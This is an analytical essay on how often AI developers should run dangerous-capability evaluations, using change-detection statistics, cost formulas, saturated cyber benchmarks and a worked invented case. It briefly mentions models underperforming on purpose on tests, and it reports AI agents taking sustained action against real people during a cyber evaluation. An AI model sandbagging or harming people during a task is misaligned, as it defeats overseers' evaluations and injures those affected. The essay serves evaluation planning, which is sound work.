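A developer that tests at fixed intervals makes no use of what it learns between rounds. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reviews a branch of statistics that deals with this problem, where the aim is to detect a change in a stream of observations as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a penalty for each observation. Its method keeps a running probability that the change has happened. The observer takes an observation when this probability is above a lower threshold and declares a change when it is above a higher one. *Quickest Change Detection* describes a case with well-behaved noise and a moderate false-alarm rate in which this method cut the number of observations by more than half, while the delay stayed within 10% of what full observation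 achieves.

The 52-day rule is a simple version of the same idea. After a clean round, the probability of an undetected jump starts near zero and climbs to about 7% by day 52, when the next round is due. Suppose the developer also runs a cheap test on day 30, when the probability is 4%. It shows a rise 60% of the time if there has been a jump and 10% of the time if there hasn't. A rise lifts the probability to 20%, so the developer should run the full round at once. A flat result lowers it to 1.8%, and the full round can wait until day 68.

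*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the theory to choosing among several tests that differ in cost and quality. Its algorithm limits how often the observer uses each test before a change, yet the detection delay stays within a constant of the best test's. The result requires every test to respond to the change, so a saturated benchmark cannot be the low-cost test.

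Developers already work in tiers like these. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes benchmark comparisons that take days and closer tests of particular obstacles to causing harm that take up to a couple of weeks. It suggests running full simulations of an attack periodically instead of for every model, because they need so many resources.

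Automated tests, though, often cost very little to run, and nearly all the expense is in building them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network and the fastest successful attack cost about $50 in computing. If a round of testing cost $10,000, including staff time, the formula would give an interval of about a week. A developer gains almost nothing by running such a test less often.

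### Four ways to relax

"Relaxing" can mean dropping a particular test, testing less often, covering fewer domains, or loosening a model's safeguards against misuse, and each of these needs its own evidence.

| Change | Evidence it needs | Events that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a dead test | Models known to differ get the same score, and a harder test separates them | The harder test saturates or proves faulty |
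| Test less often | A flat record over more compute and several methods, on a test that can detect gains | A new training method, faster scaling, better tools, or a rise on a cheap test |
| Cover fewer domains | A specific obstacle to harm that the model cannot remove, even with good elicitation | A new skill or type of input, or specialised training data |
| Loosen safeguards | Strong tests show that the model gives no material help towards harm | Any credible sign of such help, including a real incident |

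The easiest reduction to justify is dropping a test on which models already reach the maximum score. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every challenge Anthropic ran, and that Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough. Cybench scores stayed at the maximum even as cyber capabilities advanced considerably. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

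The developer still needs to replace a saturated test. OpenAI introduced a harder set of conversations to check whether its models produce forbidden content, because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. The replacement may soon saturate too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate in months. A few of the old questions are worth keeping, since a sudden fall in the score could reveal a broken setup or a model that is underperforming on purpose.

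Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when nobody builds the replacement test. Danger runs from 0 to 10 in their model, with a threshold at 5. Tests have a sensitivity at each level, and the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is e raised to minus the total sensitivity above the threshold. If sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the total is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If good tests stop at level 6 and sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond it, the total falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. Testing only at the highest levels would give the developer little warning as systems approach the threshold, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves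 out false alarms.

Testing less often requires the kind of record described above and a list of events that cancel the longer interval between tests. The list should include new versions of an existing model, because capabilities can increase without the release of a new model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first to complete Cooling Tower, another simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Frontier Model Forum also advises treating some results as valid for only a limited time, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after a release.

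To test fewer domains, a developer needs to estimate r and k for each one. If a domain has an r of 0.05 and a k of $1 million a year, and a round still costs $0.5 million, the best interval is about four and a half years, so the developer could reasonably leave that domain out of most rounds. A new route to harm would change this. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a new type of input or output that helps with laboratory biology could justify thorough testing even if the model's general scores are below the frontier. It also makes an exception for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which can be small enough to fall outside rules based on compute.

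A developer can't use one flat record of test results both to loosen safeguards and to test less often, because loosening safeguards makes more frequent testing necessary. In the inspection formula, safeguards lower k, the harm that an undetected jump in capability would do. If removing them multiplied k by four, the best interval between tests would halve. A flat record also doesn't show that loosening safeguards is safe, since an ability can plateau at a level that is already dangerous. And some decisions to loosen safeguards are irreversible. A company can restore a filter on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

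### Arguments for testing less

The argument for testing less often to save resources is mainly about experts' time. Anthropic found that frequent testing crowded out work on better tests. In the formula, c should therefore include the value of what the experts would otherwise have built. That value can be large when a single simulated network takes five months to build.

c should also include the cost of false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm delays a product at a cost of $10 million, each round costs an extra $0.5 million on average. This doubles c and lengthens the interval from 52 to 73 days. Cho and Jiang made a similar calculation for a nuclear reactor in *Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1*. They modelled the risk of core damage from undetected faults in the shutdown system and from unnecessary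 shutdowns, and found the interval between tests at which the total risk is lowest.

Tests can also do damage directly. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* notes that frequent testing can wear out standby equipment. Testing doesn't wear out an AI model, but it can affect people outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of its work. A developer can reduce this risk by making tests safer, which also lowers c, so the risk is a weak reason to permanently lengthen the interval between tests.

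### Arguments against testing less

Nobody knows k within a factor of ten, and possibly not within a factor of a hundred. Because T depends on the square root of k, a hundredfold error in k produces only a tenfold error in T. Suppose there is a 90% chance that k is $10 million a year and a 10% chance that it is $10 billion. With the more likely figure, the best interval is 163 days. But the yearly cost is proportional to k, so the developer should use the average, about $1 billion, which gives 16 days. Most of the case for frequent testing comes from the less likely value, so a developer who plans around the more likely one would test too rarely.

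Some harms also happen too quickly for any schedule. Imagine that a jump leads to a single loss H unless a test catches it within a time s. When T is longer than s, testing catches only a share s/T of jumps soon enough, so the yearly cost is

cost = c/T + rH(1 − s/T)

If rHs is greater than c, this cost keeps falling as T shrinks to s, so the developer should set T equal to s. If rHs is less than c, scheduled testing is not worth its cost. With a loss of $100 million and the earlier values of c and r, rHs equals c when s is just under four days. The developer can meet this objection by tying tests to events, so that no one inside or outside the company uses a new model until it has been through a round of testing. Scheduled tests are then there to catch the effects of changes that the developer did not plan, such as better tools on the internet.

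Zero Energy shows how abrupt a jump between models can be. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and then GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution about GPT-6.2 Astra's result: the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, a developer who had seen only zeros up to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no basis for predicting that the next flagship model would succeed in every run it completed.

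The rate of progress can change while a record accumulates. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. An r estimated from several quiet years would have fallen behind similarly, which is another reason to give older years less weight.

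Correlated failures are the most serious objection, because extra tests do not remove them. Suppose a developer runs three tests and each misses a jump in capability 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests fail together 0.8% of the time. If half of each test's misses instead come from one shared fault, such as a poor scaffold, all three fail together about 10% of the time. A fourth test on the same scaffold would barely help, but one built by another team with different tools might help a lot. It may therefore make sense for a developer to cut several similar tests and spend the savings on one that differs from the rest.

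### An invented case

Imagine a developer with a test of 100 cyberattack tasks. Over three years, six successive models have scored between 41% and 44%. Each round of testing costs $0.3 million, and the developer estimates k at $200 million a year. Without any test record, r is 0.5 and the best interval between rounds is 28 days. Taken at face value, the three years of flat scores lower r to 0.2 and lengthen the best interval to 45 days, which a manager proposes to adopt.

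The oldest model scored 41% and the newest 43%, but with 100 tasks, the data are consistent with a rise of nearly 16 points. The breakdown by task is more informative. Every model solves the same 40 tasks and no model solves another 55, so all the differences in score come from the remaining five.

Next, the developer discounts the three-year record. Effective compute grew 27-fold in that time, which counts as only 1.5 years at the normal rate of ninefold a year. The next model will use a new reinforcement learning method, so the developer halves this to 0.75 years. To check whether the test can detect gains, the developer gives ten models extra training in hacking and has experts confirm that all ten improved. The test shows a clear gain for six of them, so the developer multiplies 0.75 by 0.6, which leaves 0.45 years of record.

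The estimated rate is then 1/2.45, or 0.41 a year, assuming compute grows ninefold over the coming year. The best interval between rounds is 31 days. Because of the three-year plateau, the developer can wait three days longer between rounds, not the 17 the manager hoped for.

Before settling on 31 days, the developer reruns the oldest and newest models with twenty times as many tokens. If both scores rise by about the same amount, the developer keeps the 31-day interval. Suppose instead that the oldest model's score rises from 41% to 45% and the newest's from 43% to 62%. The 17-point gap is larger than chance would explain, so the earlier tests missed progress because their token limit was too low. If experts judge the new attacks dangerous, the record now contains a jump. With the other figures unchanged, r becomes 2/2.45, or 0.82, and the interval shrinks to 22 days, which is shorter than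 it would be if the developer had kept no record.

In either case, the developer can drop most of the 40 tasks that every model solves and put the money into harder ones. It should keep the 55 unsolved tasks, with credit for partial progress, and can cheaply run each new checkpoint on them between rounds. It should also keep the cyber domain and its safeguards, because the curve doesn't show how much harm a model at 43% could do. The first model trained with the new method should go through a full round, at the higher token limit, before anyone in the company uses it.
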